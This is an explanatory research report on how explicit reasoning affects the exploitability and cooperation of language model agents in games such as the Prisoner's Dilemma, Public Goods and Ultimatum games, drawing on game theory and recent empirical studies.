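# Does explicit reasoning make language model agents more or less exploitable in strategic interaction?

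## What do reasoning and exploitability mean for a language model agent?

A language model agent is a program that leaves decisions to a large language model. The model reads a description of its situation and writes back a message or a move, which the surrounding software carries out. In a strategic interaction, what one party gets depends on what the others do, as in haggling over a price, sharing the cost of a common resource or playing poker. People now delegate such decisions to language models, many of which write out reasoning before they act.

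Explicit reasoning could make an agent harder or easier for a counterpart to take advantage of. An agent that works through the payoffs may notice a trap it would miss if it answered quickly. It may also settle on the same move every time, argue itself out of cooperating with partners who would have returned the favour, or produce text that lets a counterpart read its plans. Weighing these possibilities requires knowing what "reasoning" and "exploitable" mean. Several different techniques are called reasoning, and "exploitable" has an exact definition in only one class of games.

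### How a model produces a move

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly.

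Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game with two choices. The prompt lists both players' earnings for every outcome and labels the actions with neutral letters. With reasoning off, the model must reply with one letter, so a single token is the whole decision. With reasoning on, it first generates many tokens about the game and ends with a sentence naming its choice. The model computes the final letter from text that includes all of those tokens.

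Reasoning before answering makes a large difference to what a model chooses. In Foster's game, when one action carried a much bigger prize than the rest, the open-weight model Qwen3.8 27B chose that action in 65 percent of its immediate replies and in 99 percent of its replies after reasoning. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model arrives at its decision by writing the rationale, because the rationale and the move are generated together. Its evidence is mostly a correlation between styles of rationale and rates of cooperation, which is weaker than Foster's comparison of replies with and without reasoning. Good analysis in the text also does not guarantee a good move. The right strategy in Foster's game is to randomise, but of the 68 replies that Foster read by hand, at least 48 contained the correct odds followed by an argument for a single action. One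 includes the words "But since I have to pick one" and then gives the action with the big prize.

### Prompts, reasoning models and effort settings

Chain-of-thought prompting is the oldest way to get such text. The user instructs an ordinary model to write out steps before answering, without changing the model itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues put a few examples with worked steps into the prompt. Kojima and colleagues found that adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than a prompt written for the task.

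A reasoning model has had further training, usually reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that turn out well. It produces long reasoning without being told to. Many reasoning models are hybrids, which *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) describes as a single set of weights with two modes, one that writes a chain of thought before responding and one that responds directly. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer finer control through effort levels, which change how much a model reasons. A model may still reason at the lowest level.

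The resulting trace can have different audiences. Sometimes only the company that serves the model sees the full trace. Foster, for example, queried models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and got back only summaries. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, can read everything when the model runs on the operator's own hardware, and researchers often read these logs. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) sorted agents' private reasoning by its main strategic logic and found that 50.8 percent of entries in the baseline game were mainly about cooperating in a game of unknown length. A counterpart sees the trace only if the operator shows it or the software leaks it, and can then predict the agent's move before making its own.

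Even the agent may lose access to its earlier reasoning. For two of Foster's models, the software that formats the conversation deletes reasoning from earlier turns, so the model can see what it said but not why. In a long negotiation, such an agent would have to reconstruct its plan at every turn.

### Three games

Much of the evidence comes from a few small games. In one, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Game theorists call a game with this structure a social dilemma.

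The Public Goods Game extends the problem to a group. Each player holds some money and decides whether to put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally among all players, including those who kept their money. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses a three-player version whose payoffs match a stake of 1 and a factor of 1.5. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 2, while the two contributors get 1 each. A player gets back only half of each unit they contribute, so they always earn more by keeping it.

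In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares; if not, both get nothing. It is rational for a responder who cares only about money to accept any positive offer, but a proposer who knows this can offer very little.

### Exploitability where one side's gain is the other's loss

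Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) gives the standard definitions. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Strategies can also be mixed, meaning that the player picks its action at random with chosen probabilities. Mixing is useful in Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Any predictable player loses, and in equilibrium both show each side half the time.

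A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever its counterpart does. A player can guarantee itself 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting, and 1 in the Public Goods Game above by keeping its money. In the Ultimatum Game the security level is 0 for both players, because the responder can refuse every offer and the proposer can offer nothing.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one side wins the other loses, these ideas fit together neatly. The most that a player can guarantee itself equals the least to which its opponent can hold it, and that common number is the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a strategy falls short of it:

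$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the agent's strategy, $v_i^*$ is the value of the game to that agent, and $b(\pi_i)$ is the opponent's best response. The difference is the agent's exploitability. To score a pair of strategies, researchers average the differences over the two players. In Matching Pennies, the value of the game is 0, and an agent that shows heads with probability $p$ loses $|2p-1|$ points per round to a best response. It loses nothing when $p = 1/2$, half a point when $p = 3/4$, and a full point when it always shows the same side.

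Exact best responses can't be computed in large games. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and the calculation has to visit all of them. Researchers instead freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Reasoning* with Solly, their agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They point out that the result is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent may exist. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an agent is to beat. As Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

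### Games in which both sides can gain

The formula is harder to apply to negotiation and cooperation, which are not zero-sum. The counterpart that maximizes its own payoff is not necessarily the one that harms the agent most. Different equilibria can also give a player different payoffs, so there may be no single value from which to subtract. Having more than two players complicates the formula too, even when the winnings sum to zero. When Dewey and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's o3 play at a table with Solly, one copy won 15 points per 100 rounds and the other lost 12 because they sat in different positions.

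Tewolde and colleagues conclude that one can measure an agent in such games only relative to a population of other agents. They report three such measures: the agent's mean payoff across all match-ups, its payoff after a simulation in which agents that earn more become more common, and deviation ratings, which rank agents somewhat like Elo scores in chess.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps closer to the original idea. It averages what each player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, a quantity that is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games this agrees with the formula above. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, however, it would give two defectors a perfect score of 0 and two cooperators a worse score of 1, even though the cooperators earn twice as much.

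Foster instead took the counterpart's equilibrium payoff as the benchmark. He used half of each model's replies to find the counterpart's best move and the other half to score that move. Against six models that reasoned but had no random number generator, the counterpart earned between 16 and 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. Every model in this test reasoned, so the results don't show whether reasoning made them exploitable.

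Other benchmarks are the security level and the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma above for ten rounds. One agent always cooperates, another always defects, and a third plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the counterpart's previous move.

| Agent's strategy | Points against a constant defector | Points against a copy of itself | Points against a best response |
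|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 20 | 18 |

The constant defector exploits the cooperator in every round, but it exploits tit-for-tat only in the first, after which both earn 1 point in each of the remaining nine rounds. No counterpart can push any of the three agents' scores lower than a constant defector does, so the first column shows each agent's worst case. Always defecting does best in that column, scoring 10, which is exactly the ten-round security level. But it also earns only 10 against a copy of itself, while the other two agents each earn 20 against copies of themselves.

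The last column assumes a counterpart that knows the agent's strategy and the number of rounds and tries to maximize its own points. Against tit-for-tat, that counterpart cooperates nine times and defects in the last round, scoring 21 points to tit-for-tat's 18. It could hold tit-for-tat to 9 points, but would then score only 12 itself. Being hard to exploit is therefore different from scoring well, and a finding that reasoning makes a model defect more often does not show which of the two has improved. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) treats them as separate quantities, a value of cooperation and a value of safety, that a player has to trade off. Conversely, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) notes that agents trained in settings where everyone can gain may learn to cooperate in a way that others can exploit.

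### Three ways to test what reasoning does

Some studies compare a model prompted to write out steps with the same model without that instruction. This holds the model fixed, but it may reason even without the instruction. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers now train ordinary models on so many step-by-step examples that the models write out steps unasked. The label "non-reasoning" can also mislead. Tewolde and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model but gave both a chain-of-thought prompt. Only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off had to answer without any explanation.

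Switching thinking on and off in a hybrid model is the cleanest design available, provided that the model stops reasoning when thinking is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave maths and science questions to three Qwen3 models with thinking disabled. A judge model found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the answers, because it had moved into the visible reply. Liu and Honavar trained hybrid models in their direct-answer mode and found that 42 to 79 percent of the improvement depended on the models' internal states moving towards the thinking mode. Two models with thinking off may therefore differ in how much thinking remains, depending on their training. Foster's one-letter replies leave no room for visible reasoning, but the two conditions also end with different instructions, which is a small confound.

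Varying effort or thinking budget avoids the switch, but it compares more reasoning with less, rather than with none. *GENSTRAT* (2026) does the most careful version of this comparison, using 260 pairs of runs. In each pair, two variants from the same model family play the same deal against the same opponent, so a difference between them cannot be due to lucky cards.

Comparing different models is the easiest way to test the effect of reasoning, but it provides the weakest evidence. In two-player Liar's Poker, Solly won 60 percent of hands against GPT-4.1 and 55 percent against the reasoning model o3. o3 calculated the odds more explicitly, so reasoning may account for the gap, but the two models also differ in their training.

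*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Reasoning models cooperated in every round, while non-reasoning models often failed to. When the researchers reran the reasoning models at minimum effort, once per condition, the models still cooperated, except for one defection by Claude 4.6. Either a little reasoning is enough in such a simple game, or the advantage came from something else in how developers built those models, and we can't tell which by comparing the models.

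## Can better reasoning make an agent easier to exploit?

Switching reasoning on and off shows how it changes an agent's moves, but the agent's payoff also depends on how its counterparts respond. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can lose by being visibly reasonable, because the other side plans around that reasonableness. But an agent that can reason through its position may also see through bluffs and recognize when being reasonable puts it at a disadvantage.

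### The price of being willing to settle

Suppose the players in an Ultimatum Game have 100 units to divide, and offers must be whole numbers. A proposer that knows the responder will accept any positive amount offers 1. If it knows the responder will reject anything below 30, it offers 30, because keeping 70 is better than getting nothing. The second responder gets more because it is willing to choose nothing over a small amount, and it never has to make that choice when it faces a proposer that knows its threshold.

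A proposer who misjudges the stubborn responder and offers 1 leaves both with nothing. If a share $m$ of proposers make this mistake, the stubborn responder earns $30(1-m)$ on average and the accommodating one earns 1, so the stubborn responder earns more as long as fewer than 29 in 30 proposers are mistaken. Smaller mistakes hurt the stubborn responder more. If the mistaken proposers offer 25, which the accommodating responder would have accepted, the stubborn responder earns less once slightly more than half of proposers are mistaken.

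A negotiator can acquire this kind of stubbornness on purpose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at \$20,000 and wants it for \$16,000. Insisting on the lower price does little good if the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits \$5,000 if he pays over \$16,000. A price of \$17,000 would now cost him a total of \$22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take \$16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is an example of commitment, which means binding oneself to a later action in a way the counterpart can believe. It fails if the seller doesn't know about it, or if the seller can find the third party and pay them to release the buyer.

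In a later book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) applies the idea to rationality, arguing that it can be a disadvantage under threat, particularly for someone who cannot conceal it. In several of his examples, losing an ability protects people. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The secret ballot leaves voters unable to prove how they voted, so anyone who wants to intimidate them cannot tell whom to punish. Reasoning before every move does the reverse by giving an agent a chance to reconsider, which the buyer's bet had ruled out.

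### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The person making a threat faces a commitment problem too. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) describes a game in which the target resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts this or punishes it. Suppose the target holds an asset worth 40, and punishment would make the target lose 100 and the threatener lose 10. Once the target has resisted, the threatener gains nothing by punishing. The threat is therefore empty unless the target has some other reason to believe it will be carried out. Ellsberg lists four ways to make the threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the target unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational.

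Game theorists use subgame perfection as a formal test for empty threats. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it remains an equilibrium from every decision point onward, including points the players never reach. "Offer 30, reject anything less" is a Nash equilibrium of the Ultimatum Game, but it fails this test because a responder offered 20 would do better to accept. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, according to Econlib, and later found a case in which he was unwilling to follow it.

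*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a store with branches in many towns, 20 in the version that Trockel (1986) restates. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. With payoffs from a later version of the game, the store earns more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if they share and −1 if they fight. The rival gets 0 by staying out, ½ by sharing and −½ in a fight. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares, and the rival enters. A fight in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the store shares in the nineteenth too. The same argument runs back to the first town, so a store that reasons this way earns 0 in every town.

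Selten accepted the logic but said that in the store's place he would fight early entrants. He wrote that mathematically trained people recognise the argument as valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior" (quoted in Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023, *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*).

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, replied that players should put probabilities on each other's later choices instead of assuming equilibrium play. If the store thinks a price war might frighten off later rivals, fighting can be its best move. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the equilibrium analysis but gave rivals a small suspicion that the store might be a type that profits from price wars. An ordinary store then has reason to fight early, because sharing even once would reveal its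 type to every later rival. With the payoffs above, a 10 percent suspicion keeps out the first 17 of 20 rivals, and a 1 percent suspicion keeps out the first 14. The store's advantage depends on concealment, because if rivals could read the calculation in which an ordinary store compares 0 with −1, their suspicion would vanish and Selten's result would return.

Reasoning backward from the end of a game can also hurt both players when neither makes threats. In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop. Each would rather stop than have the other stop on the next turn, but the payoffs grow as play goes on. In Kaneko and Ishikawa's 100-move example, players who reason backward stop at once and get 2 each, while players who always continue get 202 each. Kaneko and Ishikawa model players who can't distinguish between similar payoffs and so keep continuing. Under suitable conditions,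 one such player is enough to keep the game going almost to the end. The result comes from a model, not an experiment, but it shows how comparing payoffs more precisely can leave both players with less.

### The best act and the best policy

A target that has already received Ellsberg's kind of threat has to estimate the probability $p$ that the threatener will follow through. With the numbers above, the target loses 40 by conceding and $100p$ on average by refusing, so conceding is better when $p$ is above 0.4.

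That calculation takes the threat as given, but threateners choose whom to threaten. Assume the asset is also worth 40 to the threatener. If the threatener expects the target to concede with probability $c$, its expected gain from committing to the threat is $40c - 10(1-c)$, which is positive only if $c$ exceeds 0.2. A threatener should therefore expect to lose by committing to a threat against a target known to refuse more than four times in five. Refusal can't deter a threatener who has already committed. The table gives the target's loss in each case.

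| Threatener | Target known to concede | Target known to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commits only if the threat would pay | 40 | 0 |
| Already committed | 40 | 100 |

If a share $f$ of potential threateners are already committed, an agent that always refuses loses $100f$ per encounter on average, and one that always concedes loses 40. Refusing is better when $f$ is below 0.4. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to the share of all potential threateners who would follow through against a known refuser, not to the chance that one particular threatener will.

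Suppose that share is 10 percent. The refuser then loses 10 per encounter on average, while the conceder loses 40. Yet every threat the refuser receives comes from someone who will carry it out, so each time it could save 60 by giving in. An agent that reasons afresh after each threat will keep concluding that it should give in, and for that single decision it is right. But if threateners can foresee that it will give in, they will all threaten, and its average loss will rise to 40.

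Philosophers disagree about whether refusing at that point is rational. David Gauthier argued that if a disposition is worth having, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, responds with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and wants a slave, so the other makes himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for the other man to acquire the disposition, but that it would be irrational to act on it when doing so would kill him.

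By then Gauthier had narrowed his position. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) concedes that carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, but holds that it can be rational as part of a general policy if the agent is still better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The same test applies to a policy of refusing threats. A target that refuses a committed threat loses 100. Without the policy, it would have lost 40 this time and 40 on each earlier occasion when its reputation deterred a threat, so the policy passes the test if it has already deterred two threats. Gauthier excludes apocalyptic threats, where an agent would lose more by carrying one out than it could ever gain from the policy. A target has the same reason to make an exception when refusing would ruin it.

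For an agent's owner, the philosophical verdict matters less than whether the agent can stick to a policy and whether counterparts can see that it will. Schelling notes that a principal can send a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. The operator of a language model could write such instructions, but if the model reasons before each move, its reasoning may lead it to make an exception.

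Schelling points out that the target also has to show that it won't give in before the threatener commits, because defying a threat that is already binding only ensures that both sides suffer. This gives each party a reason to bind itself early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems would therefore commit before they had thought enough. Two of them might each resolve to punish unfair demands, discover later that they had different definitions of fairness, and end up in a war that neither wanted. An agent that deliberates longer than its counterpart may find that the counterpart has already committed.

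### How reasoning can protect an agent

Most obviously, reasoning can help an agent recognize offers that no agent should accept. If the threatened harm in the example were 30 instead of 100, giving up an asset worth 40 would be a mistake even if the threatener were certain to follow through. An agent that reacts to the threatening tone without comparing the two numbers could still give up the asset.

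Reasoning also helps an agent estimate whether a threat is a bluff. A target that puts the chance of follow-through at 0.5 will give up 40. If it works through the threatener's incentives and arrives at a correct figure of 0.2, it will refuse, at an expected loss of 20. But this protection is limited. The rivals in Kreps and Wilson's model reason flawlessly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, yet an ordinary store still bluffs most of them into staying out, because they can't rule out that it would carry out its threat.

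An agent that can analyse the other side's position in detail can undo some of its commitments. The seller in Schelling's house example could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at \$16,000 if the third party refuses. Schelling also describes negotiators who argue an opponent out of a commitment by showing that its terms are ambiguous, or that a moderate concession would be consistent with it.

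The most important reply to the commitment argument is that an agent can reason its way to commitment. Parfit argues that an agent who judges each act by ordinary self-interest already has reason to acquire a useful disposition, because acquiring it is an act with good consequences. Schelling similarly observes that sophistication sometimes suppresses sound intuitions, and that an explicit theory of strategy may restore them. Perhaps the agent most at risk is one that reasons just far enough to see that accepting 1 is better than getting 0, without considering who will make it offers later.

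The value of a reputation for refusing threats depends on who else is watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares a single victim facing many would-be threateners to a government that does not negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo grants that even an agent that considers only consequences will refuse to give a bully its lunch money if paying would invite more bullying. It gives in when the stakes are high enough, or the audience small enough, that protecting its reputation is no longer worthwhile. An agent that reasons equally well in both cases can therefore refuse a threat when it expects repeated encounters but give in to an isolated one.

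### What each account predicts

Both accounts predict that an agent which reasons about its own payoff will accept low offers in a single anonymous Ultimatum Game and give in to threats it believes. When the experimenter scripts the offers and threats in advance, giving in also earns more points. Such an experiment cannot measure the disadvantage Schelling had in mind, because no counterpart chooses whom to threaten. To measure it, researchers have to let counterparts learn the agent's habits. If reasoning undermines commitment, proposers should then offer less to the reasoning agent, and threateners should target it more often. If reasoning protects the agent, the agent should refuse more once it learns that later counterparts will see its record. It should also concede to threats whose credibility is above the 0.4 threshold and refuse those below it.

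A similar distinction applies to cooperation. On either account, reasoning should increase defection in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated game with a known last round, an agent that reasons backward from the end should defect from the start, and pairs of such agents should earn less than pairs that don't reason. An agent that instead models its partner should stop cooperating with one that always defects, but should keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat player until near the end. Averaging cooperation rates across partners would hide this difference, so experimenters need to report results for each type of partner.

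The effect of showing an agent's reasoning to its counterpart should depend on what the reasoning says. A proposer who reads "any positive amount is better than nothing" should lower its offer towards 1, while one who reads a firm minimum of 30 should raise its offer to 30. By the commitment argument, a stated minimum helps the agent only if the proposer reads it before making an offer and has reason to think the agent will act on it. If agents often write one thing and do another, or write whatever will impress the reader, proposers should learn to ignore the text. An agent's code would be stronger evidence of what it will do, and program equilibrium is the theory of agents that choose their moves based on each other's code.

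## Do models cooperate less when they reason?

In a social dilemma played only once, an agent that works out its own payoffs has a reason to defect. Two studies published in 2025 found that reasoning often made language models much less cooperative. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, and evidence from 2026 suggests that who built a model and when can affect its cooperation far more than whether it reasons.

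### Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tests GPT-4o, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, in a four-player Public Goods Game. Each player starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The pool doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. The prompt left open whether more rounds would follow.

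GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it had to choose immediately. When researchers made it write a fixed number of reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by roughly 60 percent with five or six steps, and to 33 percent with 15. In another condition, letting GPT-4o see and revise its first answer cut cooperation by 58 percent. The model was the same throughout, so the extra deliberation caused the fall. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximize its self-interest.

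We can use these rates to calculate what GPT-4o gained and lost by reasoning. As in the three-player version, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. An agent that contributes with probability $p$ therefore earns an average of $100-50p$ points alongside three free-riders, compared with a security level of 100, and $100+100p$ alongside three copies of itself.

| GPT-4o's answer | Contributes | Earns with three free-riders | Earns with three copies |
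|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 96% | 52 | 196 |
| After 15 steps | 33% | 83.5 | 133 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o harder to exploit, but groups of GPT-4o agents earned less when they reasoned. If an operator's agents met only these two kinds of group, the version that answers immediately would earn more whenever more than a third of the groups consisted of copies.

### Five model families in six games

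Li and Shirado next compared models with and without reasoning from five developers, running each model 100 times in each of six games. Three of the games measure cooperation. In the Dictator Game, the model divides 100 points with a partner who has no say in the split. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, it can give its 100 points to a partner, who receives double. The third is the Public Goods Game described above.

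The other three games measure how willing the model is to pay to punish bad behaviour. As the responder in an Ultimatum Game, the model names the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, it has given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can pay to take 30 points from that partner. In third-party punishment, it sees one player take points from another and can pay to fine the taker. The table gives percentages first without reasoning, then with it.

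| Models compared | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates | Public Goods: contributes | Ultimatum: lowest offer accepted | Second-party: punishes | Third-party: punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
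| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Cooperation fell in all 15 comparisons, but in the first three rows the two models also differ in their training. Only the Claude and Qwen rows compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and the size of the effect differs greatly between them. Qwen3-30B went from always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate fell by only four points.

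All five reasoning models were less likely to punish a partner who had cheated them, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished slightly more when they saw someone else being cheated. These two also demanded more in the Ultimatum Game. DeepSeek's R1 would accept no less than 22 points, compared with 10 for V3. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, would accept about 6 points less when it reasoned, which made it easier to exploit as a responder even though reasoning had made it harder to exploit as a contributor.

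Li and Shirado always made "Option A" the cooperative or punishing choice, which may exaggerate how generous the models are without reasoning. A model that tends to pick the first option when it answers quickly would appear both cooperative and willing to punish. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o chose Option A only 13 percent of the time in second-party punishment.

### Who exploits whom in a mixed group?

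Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds of the Public Goods Game. The agents saw everyone's earlier choices and earnings. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, or 983 per agent, while all-o1 groups earned 740, or 185 per agent. These totals seem to count only gains above the 100 points that each player starts a round with, because a group that always contributed would gain exactly 4,000.

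In groups that mixed the two models, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in early rounds. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so any difference in earnings comes from what each player kept. Li and Shirado report that GPT-4o started by contributing 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. At those rates, in a group with two of each, an o1 agent would earn about 195 points in the first round and a GPT-4o agent about 120. GPT-4o was subsidising o1, but it still earned more than the 100 points it could have guaranteed itself.

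GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. o1 contributed slightly more than it had at first. In evenly mixed groups, the overall contribution rate started at 57.5 percent and ended below 50. GPT-4o, though not a reasoning model, could therefore partly protect itself by responding to earlier rounds. o1's free-riding also reduced the cooperation it benefited from, and Li and Shirado conclude that this eroded its advantage over agents in all-GPT-4o groups.

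### Giving groups the power to punish

Groups of people often sustain cooperation by rewarding contributors and fining free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment with human players to give language models the same option. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two institutions, then contributes up to 20 tokens to that institution's pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6, and the institution's members share it equally.

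In the sanctioning institution, members can then spend more tokens to reward or fine each other. Each token spent either gives the recipient one token or takes away three. The other institution has no rewards or fines. If all seven contribute everything and nobody fines anyone, each earns 52 tokens per round; if nobody contributes, each earns 40. Agents can see what others did, but the software changes their identifiers every round, so they can't repay or punish a particular agent later. The prompts contain the rules but don't give the agents a goal.

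| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the sanctioning institution | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
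| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model, and none of the four free-rode. Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than the human average of 18.3 tokens. The o1-mini groups cooperated at first, then left the sanctioning institution and ended up contributing nothing.

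The three o3-mini rows, which vary reasoning effort within a single model, show a mixed result. Average contributions rose with effort, but earnings fell. At high effort the agents swung between large contributions and free-riding, and they used more fines relative to rewards. They earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. Only fines can reduce a group's earnings below 40, since each one costs the sender one token and the target three. The high-effort result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, so it may not be typical.

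Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into economic reasoning, social cooperation, risk management, and control and strategy. Agents in groups that grew more cooperative gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups that collapsed, and talked about steering the game, for example by using sanctions, 38 points more often. Agents in collapsing groups more often appealed to the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points), the benefits of free-riding (28 points) and a wish to keep things simple (27 points). These are only correlations between what agents wrote and what they did.

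Every agent in this experiment, including the ordinary models, had to justify its decisions. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrote that full contributions would raise the project's earnings and might influence how others rewarded it. The study therefore compares models trained to reason at length with models that only explain their decisions.

### Taking the reasoning away from the same model

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) made a cleaner comparison between agents that reasoned briefly before choosing an action and agents that had to output only the action. Seven open-weight models each played copies of themselves in four games lasting up to 500 rounds. The prompt stated that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another, and it instructed the agents to maximize their total long-run payoff. The study also varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none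 to 80.

Two of the games haven't been described yet. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant gets the lower amount plus 2, and the higher claimant gets the lower amount minus 2. Each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other, which pushes both claims down to 2. The study counts only a claim of 5 as cooperation. In the Trust Game, two players get 10 points each if they trust each other and 4 each if neither does.

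When agents could see 80 rounds of history, reasoning cut Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game from 100 to 6.9 percent. Reasoning also cut cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, from 85.2 to 8.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 100 to 35.3 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Both players in each match were copies of the same model, so there was no exploiter. In the Trust Game, each Llama agent's earnings fell from 10 points per round to 4.66.

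Liu and colleagues chose these figures to show the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game, with history length held constant, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17, left it unchanged in seven and raised it in four. On average, cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B, whose cooperation collapsed in the Trust Game, cooperated in every round of the other three games with or without reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning did not change cooperation for five of the seven models.

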